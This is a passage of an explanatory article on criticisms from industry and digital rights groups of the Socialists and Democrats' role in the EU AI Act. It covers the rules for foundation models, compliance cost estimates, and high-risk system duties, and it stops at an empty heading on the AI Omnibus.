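# Criticisms of the Socialists and Democrats' approach to the EU AI Act from industry and digital rights groups

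## What the Socialists and Democrats sought in the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group in the European Parliament, supplied one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law and present much of it as their own achievement. Business associations, companies and some national governments objected that the rules Parliament wanted were too heavy and would hold back European firms. Digital rights organisations objected that the final deal left police and border authorities too free. Most of these critics addressed Parliament, its negotiators or the deal as a whole rather than the S&D specifically.

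### The Group and its negotiators

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups based on political affiliation rather than nationality. The Socialists and Democrats group includes national social democratic and allied parties, such as Germany's Social Democrats, Spain's Socialists and Italy's Democratic Party. It had 140 members, about a fifth of the chamber, when Parliament took its final vote on the AI Act, according to HowTheyVote.eu's public record of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its president is Iratxe García Pérez, a Spanish Socialist.

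Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act jointly, so it had two co-rapporteurs: Brando Benifei of Italy's Democratic Party, for the Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's report on a proposed law, speaks for Parliament on it and leads the talks with the other institutions. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the political group that receives the file appoints the rapporteur, and each of the other groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments and represent it in the negotiations.

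Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member, was the Group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee. He had already been rapporteur for a 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law, which the Group's *S&Ds on artificial intelligence* described as a call for a ban on facial recognition by police and courts. Vitanov himself used the word "moratorium", and he also opposed predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast who will offend or where. The Group's position on police technology therefore dates from the same year as the Commission's proposal.

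### How the law came about

For most EU laws, the Commission, the EU's executive, makes a proposal, and Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must then agree on an identical text. They usually do so in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from all three institutions. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes the process. Parliament first adopts a mandate. The rapporteur then leads its team, a committee chair or vice-chair presides, and the shadow rapporteurs take part. The negotiators work through a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise, while staff prepare the technical points in separate meetings. After a deal, members of Parliament can still propose amendments in plenary, but any amendment that passes reopens the talks with the Council.

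No single group can write a law under this procedure. Benifei needed a majority in Parliament before he could negotiate, and he recalls in *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025) having to hold together a broad and politically mixed majority. Some groups pressed for simpler rules and economic growth, others for explicit bans. The Council then had to agree to every clause. The final vote was on the whole package, so the Group's 129 votes in favour, with none against and one abstention, do not show that it approved of every provision. Because Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what negotiators say in trilogues, outsiders can rarely trace a particular clause to one group.

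The main dates are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council unanimously adopts its position, according to the chronology in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency wrote for member states' ambassadors.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported. The first trilogue follows the same day.
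- 8 December 2023: the negotiators reach a political deal after a final round of about 36 hours spread over three days.
- 2 February 2024: the ambassadors of all 27 member states approve the text.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, the figures in Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024).
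- August 2024: the law enters into force, with most duties due to apply only later.

### The risk tiers

The law sorts AI systems by what people use them for. White & Case's *Dawn of the EU's AI Act* (2023), a law firm's summary of the deal, distinguishes four tiers. The top tier covers uses banned as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics). The next tier, high-risk systems, includes tools for recruiting staff, deciding school admissions or assisting the police, as well as AI in medical devices. These remain legal, but the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, must control its risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The deployer, who uses the system in its own work, has separate duties.

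The main requirement for limited-risk systems such as chatbots is that users must know they are dealing with a machine. No new obligations apply to everything else, from spam filters to AI in video games. Foundation models, the large models behind services like ChatGPT, are hard to classify by use because one model can serve many purposes. Separate rules therefore apply to them, with extra requirements for the most powerful.

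The Commission proposed this tiered structure in 2021. Benifei writes that its proposal already reflected many of Parliament's earlier requests, including the risk-based approach. The Group focused on what each tier should contain.

### What the Group says it won

The S&D Group published a list of its successes at each of the last three stages. *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* described Parliament's position of June 2023. *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence* followed the December deal. *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds* came with the final vote in March 2024. The claims changed between the first list and the later two.

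| Subject | Claim in June 2023 | Claim in December 2023 or March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public spaces | A ban | No mention |
| Predictive policing | A ban | A ban on predicting whether a person might commit a crime |
| Emotion recognition | A ban in areas such as border management, policing and education | A ban in workplaces and education |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A duty on companies and authorities that deploy AI | A duty on deployers |
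| AI at work | A duty to involve trade unions, with a view to agreement, before use | A duty to inform workers and their representatives |
| Foundation models | Scope extended to systems like ChatGPT | Clear rules for powerful models |

The Group put the fundamental rights impact assessment first in its December list. This assessment is a record, made before a high-risk system is used, of how the system could harm people's rights. The Group also claimed credit for widening the law's aims to cover democracy, the rule of law and the environment, for requiring staff to have some understanding of AI, and for labels on AI-generated content.

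In March 2024 Benifei said that the Group had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions". That may be true of the principle, but the Group's own lists show that it gave ground on substance. Unions would be informed rather than consulted, the ban on emotion recognition no longer covered police and border guards, and the complete ban on live facial recognition gained exceptions. Benifei had been franker about workplace AI in December 2023, when he said that the AI Act could not fully deal with it and that the EU needed a separate law.

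### Demands the Group shared

Other groups claimed several of the same successes. On the day of the June 2023 vote, the Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* credited the Greens with the safeguards on fundamental rights and the environment. Their shadow rapporteur, Kim van Sparrentak, also welcomed binding rules for models like ChatGPT. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, described Parliament as united in wanting hard rules for such models.

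Biometric surveillance divided Parliament, with the Socialists and Democrats in the majority. The centre-right European People's Party wanted exceptions that would let police use live facial recognition after a terrorist attack or to find missing people. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the issue had divided the party from the liberals, the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and The Left, and that the plenary rejected all its amendments on the subject. Vitanov argued in the debate that people who want to hide from such systems will succeed and innocent people will suffer the consequences. The liberal Karen Melchior also takes credit for the result, writing in *AI Act* that "we" closed the loopholes in the Commission's version.

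The provisions on work seem most clearly the Group's own. It raised them in all three statements, and in June 2023 Benifei singled out the consultation of unions. They were also among the demands weakened most in the trilogues.

### The critics

Biometric Update reported that DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, responded to Parliament's vote in June 2023 by objecting to two additional assessments that companies would have to complete. It also asked for a long transition period and for access in every country to a sandbox, where firms can test systems under a regulator's supervision. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had more direct access to the negotiations. Bertuzzi told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that national governments were the bigger lobbyists in Brussels, and that Mistral had helped to shape the French position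 through a co-founder who had been a state secretary.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, in a joint paper obtained by Euractiv (2023). The paper challenged Parliament's position, which the Group had backed, but did not criticise the Group by name. Vitanov later spoke of "immense pressure" from industry, lobbyists and certain member states.

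On the other side were European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that campaigns against biometric mass surveillance, which the campaigners define as the untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data, such as faces, to watch people in public spaces. They were the Group's allies on this subject before they criticised the deal. A recording released by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of Parliament, shows that Benifei and Vitanov both spoke at a meeting where EDRi and four other organisations argued for a ban. In its response to the June 2023 vote, carried in EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023), EDRi approved of the ban but complained about remaining gaps in human rights protection.

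That autumn the campaigners directed their criticism at the governments. A civil society letter, published as ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), warned that the Council's position would legitimise surveillance instead of limiting it. Campaigners criticised Parliament once it had agreed to the compromise. Mher Hakobyan, an adviser at Amnesty International, said in *EU*, the organisation's reaction to the deal, that all three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance".

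### Party lines and institutional lines

Two of the governments negotiating with Benifei had leaders from his own political family. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was a Social Democrat who governed with the Greens and the liberals. Spain's Socialist-led government held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated on behalf of the governments. Both countries had agreed to the Council's unanimous position of December 2022, which gave police wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed.

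Germany resisted the AI Act most clearly on foundation models. Its government signed the November paper, but by early 2024 the opposition in Berlin came from Volker Wissing, the liberal digital minister. Bertuzzi reported that Wissing's coalition partners left him isolated and that he had to drop his reservations. The Social Democrats are therefore hard to blame for the last weeks of German hesitation, but they still bear some responsibility for the November paper because they led the government that signed it.

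Spain's record varied by subject. In July 2023 its presidency asked the other governments whether they could be flexible about Parliament's impact assessments, according to Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) reported on the day the final round began that the presidency had proposed graduated obligations for foundation models, which France, Germany and Italy refused to support. On policing, however, the presidency's note of October 2023 proposed to limit the bans Parliament had added and keep nearly all the Council's exceptions for law enforcement. It also offered to cut the list of crimes that could justify live facial recognition from 32 to 16 and to require a judge's decision. A presidency has to bargain within the mandate the other governments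 give it, so the note is weak evidence of what Spain itself preferred.

The conflict also divided the Group. In *The Member States' Wish List*, an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, Henning wrote that García Pérez and Tudorache seemed to have supported the Council's policing demands for a time during the final trilogue, while Benifei opposed them. Henning explained that García Pérez's party governed Spain and wanted to present a successful compromise. Henning was cautious in this account and relied on Euractiv's coverage. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a counter-offer with more bans.

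In Italy, party and institutional divisions coincided. Benifei's Democratic Party opposed Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government, and they gave rival accounts of the negotiations after the final vote. ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024) quoted Undersecretary Alessio Butti praising the government's "serious, silent" work to make the Italian line prevail. Benifei called the same government "very absent and sometimes confused".

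## The objection to regulating foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal set no separate duties for foundation model developers. Parliament added them in June 2023 as Article 28b. Executives attacked Parliament's text within weeks, and in November the French, German and Italian governments asked for a code of conduct instead. These critics addressed Parliament or the EU institutions as a whole rather than the S&D Group, though Benifei defended the article in the trilogues.

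### Parliament's Article 28b

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets no size threshold for these duties. They covered models that companies sold on their own, built into products or released under open-source licences. Before putting a model on the market, the provider had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and record any that it could not remove;
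- use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- make the model adequately predictable, interpretable, correctable, safe and secure, and test it extensively, for example with independent experts;
- follow standards for saving energy, once these existed, and enable the model to log its consumption;
- write documentation and instructions that would help companies building on the model to meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
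- run a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for complying with the article;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, also had to ensure people knew they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Parliament stopped short of treating every foundation model as high-risk. OpenAI had lobbied against that classification, according to a TIME magazine investigation summarised by Krempl and Hahn in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. Parliament adopted amendments similar to those the company had proposed.

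### The two tiers of the final law

The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and divides them into two tiers. The basic duties in Article 53 apply to both. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

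The law defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale, with effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

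Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong to this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Most providers therefore avoided the broad duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Articles 53 and 55 also contain no duty to save energy, run a quality management system or register the model. However, the final law is stricter than Parliament's text on copyright. Every provider needs a compliance policy, and the public summary covers all training content, not only protected works. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed and narrowed other parts of the AI Act, left Articles 51 and 53 unchanged.

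### Whether the risk lies in the model or its use

In a June 2023 open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), more than 150 executives objected that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault and three founders of Mistral AI. Cédric O, who led Mistral's lobbying, signed only as a former French secretary of state.

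In a November 2023 statement quoted by Willison (2023), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C and argued that governments ban malware, not the language people write it in. The next day, President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event that the EU should regulate uses rather than technologies, according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023).

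France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper (an informal position paper) on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would write guidelines, and sanctions would be possible only after repeated breaches. Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would, for example, cover OpenAI's ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

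The comparison with C leaves out how much companies depend on a model's developer. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is responsible for the tool, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests, so it needs information from the developer to meet its own duties. The three governments implicitly accepted this when they asked for data sheets, so they disagreed with Parliament mainly about how many duties developers should have and whether authorities could enforce them.

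The executives also conceded that a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before release were "requirements that must be enforced". This is hard to reconcile with a law that regulates only uses, because safety testing before release applies to a model before customers have used it. Their real objection was to detailed compliance rules in legislation. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU body to adapt the details in dialogue with business.

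According to Krempl and Hahn, Tudorache, the liberal co-rapporteur, replied that an "aggressive lobby of a few" was hijacking other companies and that the text required only transparency. This answer was his own, not the Group's, and it understated Article 28b, which also required testing, risk reduction and quality management.

The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE returned to the argument after the December deal in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023). In it, director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned an approach based on uses. The idea was not new, since Parliament had adopted Article 28b six months earlier. The complaint fits the compromise wording better, because the Commission proposed its version only in late November.

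### The cost of compliance

The executives predicted "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" but gave no figures. Bonefeld-Dahl warned that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. The association cited a cost of about €300,000 for a firm of 50 people, from a study supporting the impact assessment for the Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal had no rules for foundation models, so the figure does not measure the cost of such rules.

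A direct estimate appeared just before the final trilogue, in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit organisation working on AI governance, chose Article 28b because it was the most demanding text under negotiation. It compared the cost of complying with the investment needed to build a model. These are its figures for the smallest and largest models it considered, measured by the number of operations used in training:

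| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60,683,754 | €1,992,524,559 |

For the smaller model, the three compliance costs total €823,662, or 1.36% of the €60,683,754 investment. The Future Society reported 1.34% because it rounded the three shares down before adding them. For the larger model, the share is 0.07%, because the investment is about 33 times as high while the compliance cost is less than twice as high.

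Some assumptions probably make the compliance cost too high. For example, the internal evaluation assumes five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society put at two to three times the European level. Other assumptions make the investment look large, which lowers the compliance share. The calculation includes €41.4 million in labour costs for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022, and this is more than two-thirds of the investment in the smaller model. Without any labour costs, the compliance share would be about 4.3%. A small European company would fall between that figure and the original result if its other costs were the same. The calculation also assumes that developers buy their chips. A company that rents computing power needs less capital, which would also raise the share.

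The estimate also omits the costs of a delayed release, of summarising copyrighted training material, and of liability, which was one of the executives' two complaints. It excludes models below 10^24 operations, and none of the companies it listed above that level was European. The organisation favoured stricter rules than those under negotiation and called its own work "back-of-the-envelope calculations". Its figures are good evidence that Article 28b would not have deterred a company the size of OpenAI or Google, but much weaker evidence about the start-ups that the executives wanted to protect.

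The final law removed much of that burden. A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below the threshold for systemic risk, so its provider has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. The law would not impose most of the evaluation costs in the table.

Experience since then has not yet settled the matter. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that its AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Industry groups still complained in 2025 about the burden of reporting duties and prescriptive rules, but their complaints cannot be used to test The Future Society's percentages.

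### Whether companies and investors would leave

The executives warned that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw from European foundation models, creating a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. Macron made a similar argument in Toulouse on 11 December 2023, three days after the deal. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) quoted his warning against regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". Macron noted that British companies would not face the same restrictions and said the EU would have to revisit the rules if it lost leading firms. French media took the remarks partly as an attack on Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the law. France nevertheless approved the text in February 2024.

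The duties in Article 28b applied to any provider that put a model on the EU market, wherever it had its headquarters, so a company could avoid them only by giving up European customers. The Conference Board, a business research group, recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to leave the EU market over the AI Act but soon backtracked. His reversal suggests that a large company may find the European market too valuable to abandon.

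Start-ups are less able than large companies to absorb new costs. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Fortune that "the Googles of this world" have "an armada of lawyers", whereas small firms might hesitate to start a project, or to start it in Europe. Ringe also saw a possible advantage in the EU regulating first, since other countries had copied its data protection law. The warning about start-ups is plausible but hard to test, because there is little data on companies that were never started.

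### Benifei's case for enforceable rules

Benifei's reply to the three governments was mainly about enforcement rather than cost. According to Agence Europe, he acknowledged on 15 November 2023 that the deadlock might be resolved by taking the rules for foundation models out of the law and leaving them to a future AI body and later implementing acts. He added that delegating the matter was "not the desired scenario".

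A week later the co-rapporteur took a firmer position. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," Benifei told Briganti (2023), in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*. Benifei argued that the three governments' plan gave companies no incentive to respect rules they had set for themselves. OpenAI's leadership crisis that month had shown how unstable the governance of such companies could be. Benifei wanted "clear obligations" backed by sanctions but was willing to narrow the range of models they covered.

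This position was close to the eventual deal, which kept binding duties and reserved the heavier ones for fewer models. Discussing the rules for powerful models in the S&D Group's statement on the agreement, Benifei said, "we really wanted enforceability". The Group can reasonably claim to have helped defend enforceability, but not to have preserved Article 28b. Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, also rejected the three governments' non-paper, publicly calling their proposal unacceptable.

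### The code of practice

The final law also gave the three governments part of what they wanted. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is available. Those that do not follow the code must show the Commission that they comply by other means. Unlike self-regulation, the code rests on legal duties that apply to every provider, whether or not it signs. Its wording still matters because the law does not specify how to assess a systemic risk.

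Independent experts began drafting the code in 2024. On 17 February 2025 Benifei told a parliamentary committee of "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and access to it for companies building on a model, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. The third draft caused a sharper dispute. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, traced the changes between drafts. The first draft named large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, while the second referred more generally to manipulation that threatened democratic values. Both included large-scale discrimination. The third draft made it optional for providers to consider risks to democracy and fundamental rights.

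Benifei and other former negotiators protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They wrote that voluntary assessment "was never the intention" of the deal and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. The signatories represented much of the original negotiating team and included Vitanov, members of three groups other than the Socialists and Democrats, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish presidency.

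The legal definition partly supports them, since it mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. But it also limits systemic risks to those specific to highly capable models. Smaller models can discriminate too, so the drafters had some basis for arguing that discrimination did not automatically qualify as a systemic risk. The letter answered that a provider must assess all the listed risks once its model falls into the upper tier.

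Benifei told Meyer that there was pressure from the United States, but that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. European industry was also pressing for concessions. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" improvement and considered its reporting duties too cumbersome.

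The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Benifei said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said that providers had won "important concessions" and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Andrews reported these remarks in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, along with a protest by Benifei and four members from other groups. The five alleged that late changes had removed public transparency measures and weakened risk assessment, and asked why Parliament had not seen the final draft when most providers reportedly had.

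Benifei and Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the law, nevertheless urged providers to sign the code in full. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reported their warning that the code's value would depend on the AI Office's monitoring and willingness to act. According to Andrews, the technology industry association CCIA Europe said publicly that the code was too prescriptive and went beyond the law, and that its copyright provisions had become worse even though the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, later confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

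## The objections to the rules for high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either on a list of sensitive uses or built into regulated products. Business associations objected to the cost of these duties, while digital rights groups objected to the exceptions. Almost all of these critics directed their objections at the Commission, lawmakers in general or the finished law rather than the S&D Group. But the Group counts one of the disputed duties, the fundamental rights impact assessment, among its successes, and in 2026 it claimed to have defended the law against deregulation.

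### What a provider must do

Suppose a start-up wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the law's list of high-risk uses, so the company must identify and reduce the risks, check that its training data are suitable and examine them for bias. The software must keep logs, and recruiters must be able to understand its results and overrule them. The company must test accuracy, robustness and security, and write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for employers. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. It must also register the system in an EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

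Article 17 of the AI Act also requires a quality management system, with written procedures that cover, for example, who approves design changes, how staff test new versions, how the company handles data and who is responsible for mistakes. Medical device makers normally have such a system already because the rules for their products require one, but a start-up selling its first recruitment tool may have to build one from scratch.

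### The cost for a single firm

The industry estimate of €300,000 for a 50-person firm covered a single AI-enabled product, according to *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by DIGITALEUROPE and 32 national associations. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, carried out the underlying study with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

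In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, used the same CEPS study to estimate costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that its study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a new quality management system and €71,400 a year for maintaining it. CEPS suspected that the Center had added the yearly maintenance cost to the highest setup estimate, which gives €401,400.

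That sum is a reasonable first-year estimate for a firm that has no quality management system and whose costs fall at the top of the range. At the bottom, the first year would cost €264,400. A firm can use the same procedures for its next product, so neither amount is a per-product cost, and a firm that already has a system pays less from the start. The same qualifications apply to DIGITALEUROPE's later figure. However, CEPS accepted that the costs matter for small companies, and a start-up without a system could still face a bill close to DIGITALEUROPE's figure.

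The Commission had expected much lower costs. Its 2021 impact assessment put companies' maximum compliance costs and administrative burden at €10,000, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service. The Commission later acknowledged that several of its estimates could be too low.

### The €30 billion claim

The Center for Data Innovation also claimed that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. According to CEPS's reconstruction, the Center took the study's estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system and applied it to all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems and the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%.

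The effect is easy to see with an imaginary €100 billion of AI spending:

| Share of spending on high-risk systems | Compliance cost at 17% |
|---|---|
| 100% | €17 billion |
| 35% | €5.95 billion |
| 15% | €2.55 billion |
| 10% | €1.7 billion |
| 5% | €0.85 billion |

With a 10% share, the Center's €30 billion figure falls to €3 billion over five years, or €600 million a year. Even this is too high if companies already do some of the required work. If they did half of it anyway, the cost would be €300 million a year.

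The 35% in the table comes from another claim by the Center, that high-risk sectors make up about 35% of the economy by value. CEPS objected that the law covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not all educational software.

The 10% is also an assumption, and CEPS invited researchers to challenge it. The figure is high-risk systems' share of the number of AI systems, but the calculation should use their share of spending. If they cost more to develop than other systems, as medical software may, the total would be higher. CEPS was also defending its own study. Still, no plausible share of high-risk systems would justify applying the 17% to all AI spending.

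### From cost to competitiveness

In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE's director general raised the estimates in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), putting the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. Bonefeld-Dahl warned that this could take up to 40% of a smaller firm's profits. The €320,000 comes from the 2021 study. For the €600,000, Bonefeld-Dahl cited a German AI Association study that put annual operations at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and staff at €100,000. If the €600,000 is the sum of these, it includes a yearly expense in the initial cost. The €31 billion in the headline does not appear in the article.

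For the whole economy, Bonefeld-Dahl gave DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year. This is more than five times the €600 million above, but the two figures are hard to compare because AI spending has grown since 2021 and the final law also covers foundation models.

Industry groups also rely on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Niestadt quotes its warning that excessive regulatory burden "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". Draghi argued that costs accumulate with each new law and make it harder for firms to enter a market. Bonefeld-Dahl compared the extra investment of up to €800 billion a year that Draghi called for with compliance costs of around €500 billion. But DIGITALEUROPE produced the €500 billion figure itself by scaling up an estimate from 2014, and the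 figure covers EU rules in general. The AI Act's €3.3 billion would be less than 1% of that total.

A high cost per firm does not prove that Europe has lost competitiveness. American and Chinese companies must meet the same requirements when they sell high-risk systems in the EU, although European firms may depend more on that market. Most high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply when Bonefeld-Dahl said that Europe receives only 7.5% of global AI investment, so they could have affected this share only through companies' expectations.

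Bonefeld-Dahl gave an example of lost innovation. Animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at a factory and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. It abandoned the project after assessing the AI Act's requirements. This is better evidence than any of the totals, but the company is anonymous and the account comes from a lobby group. Regulators also have good reason to check a camera that decides whether a machine must stop for a person.

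Scholars disagree about the law's effect on innovation. Niestadt cites Holst and colleagues, who found that some transparency requirements may affect innovation, and Väyrynen and colleagues, who argued that the law sets "guardrails, not barriers" and that its clarity could make innovators more confident.

After the December deal, BusinessEurope (2023), a confederation of business federations, complained of a lack of clarity and warned that legal uncertainty could hamper investment. Events have supported this complaint better than they have supported the cost totals, since the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were still not ready in early 2026.

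### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even if its use is on the list. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already done, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. It never covers systems that profile people. A program that sorts job applications by language could therefore qualify, while the start-up's program for ranking applicants could not.

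In *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), CCIA Europe welcomed the fact that developers could show that a system does not pose a high risk. It criticised much of the rest of the agreement and complained that some low-risk systems would face strict requirements "without further justification".

Digital rights groups saw the same clause as a concession to lobbying. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other organisations called the classification of risks "a self-regulatory exercise" in a joint analysis, which Amnesty International published as *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Under the Commission's original proposal, every system on the list would have had to meet the requirements.

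Both descriptions are accurate. Without an exemption, the language sorter would need the same documentation and testing as the ranking program, for little benefit to applicants. But the provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and it saves money if it decides that it is. Parliament's June 2023 position also contained an exemption, but it required the provider to notify a national authority, which could object within three months. Under the final law, the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system, and authorities can challenge the classification later. The safeguard therefore depends largely on what the provider has to put in the register.

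### Impact assessments without a duty to prevent harm

The fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to address risks that providers miss because they cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use their systems. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out the assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs.

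Amnesty International and its partners had campaigned for these assessments and counted their inclusion as a success. They objected, however, that deployers must list the risks but need not decide whether those risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law, or prevent them where possible. Deployers specify measures only for when risks materialise, they wrote, "likely once the harm has already been done". They also noted that negotiators had, at a late stage, removed the requirement to involve outside groups and affected people. Police and migration authorities need not publish summaries of their assessments.

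Suppose a welfare office plans to use a system that flags suspicious benefit claims. It might record that the system could wrongly flag people with irregular incomes, name an official to review the results and set up a complaints procedure. It would then have completed the assessment, even if it expected many wrongful accusations, and Article 27 itself would not require the office to abandon the system. Other laws may still forbid it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities when they apply EU law, and the provider has its own duty to reduce risks.

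Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required deployers to produce a detailed plan to mitigate the harm or refrain from using the system. The Group's later lists of successes include the assessment without mentioning that this requirement was dropped. The Group can fairly claim to have helped bring the assessment into the law, but the version it celebrated was much weaker than the one its members had voted for.

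### The AI Omnibus

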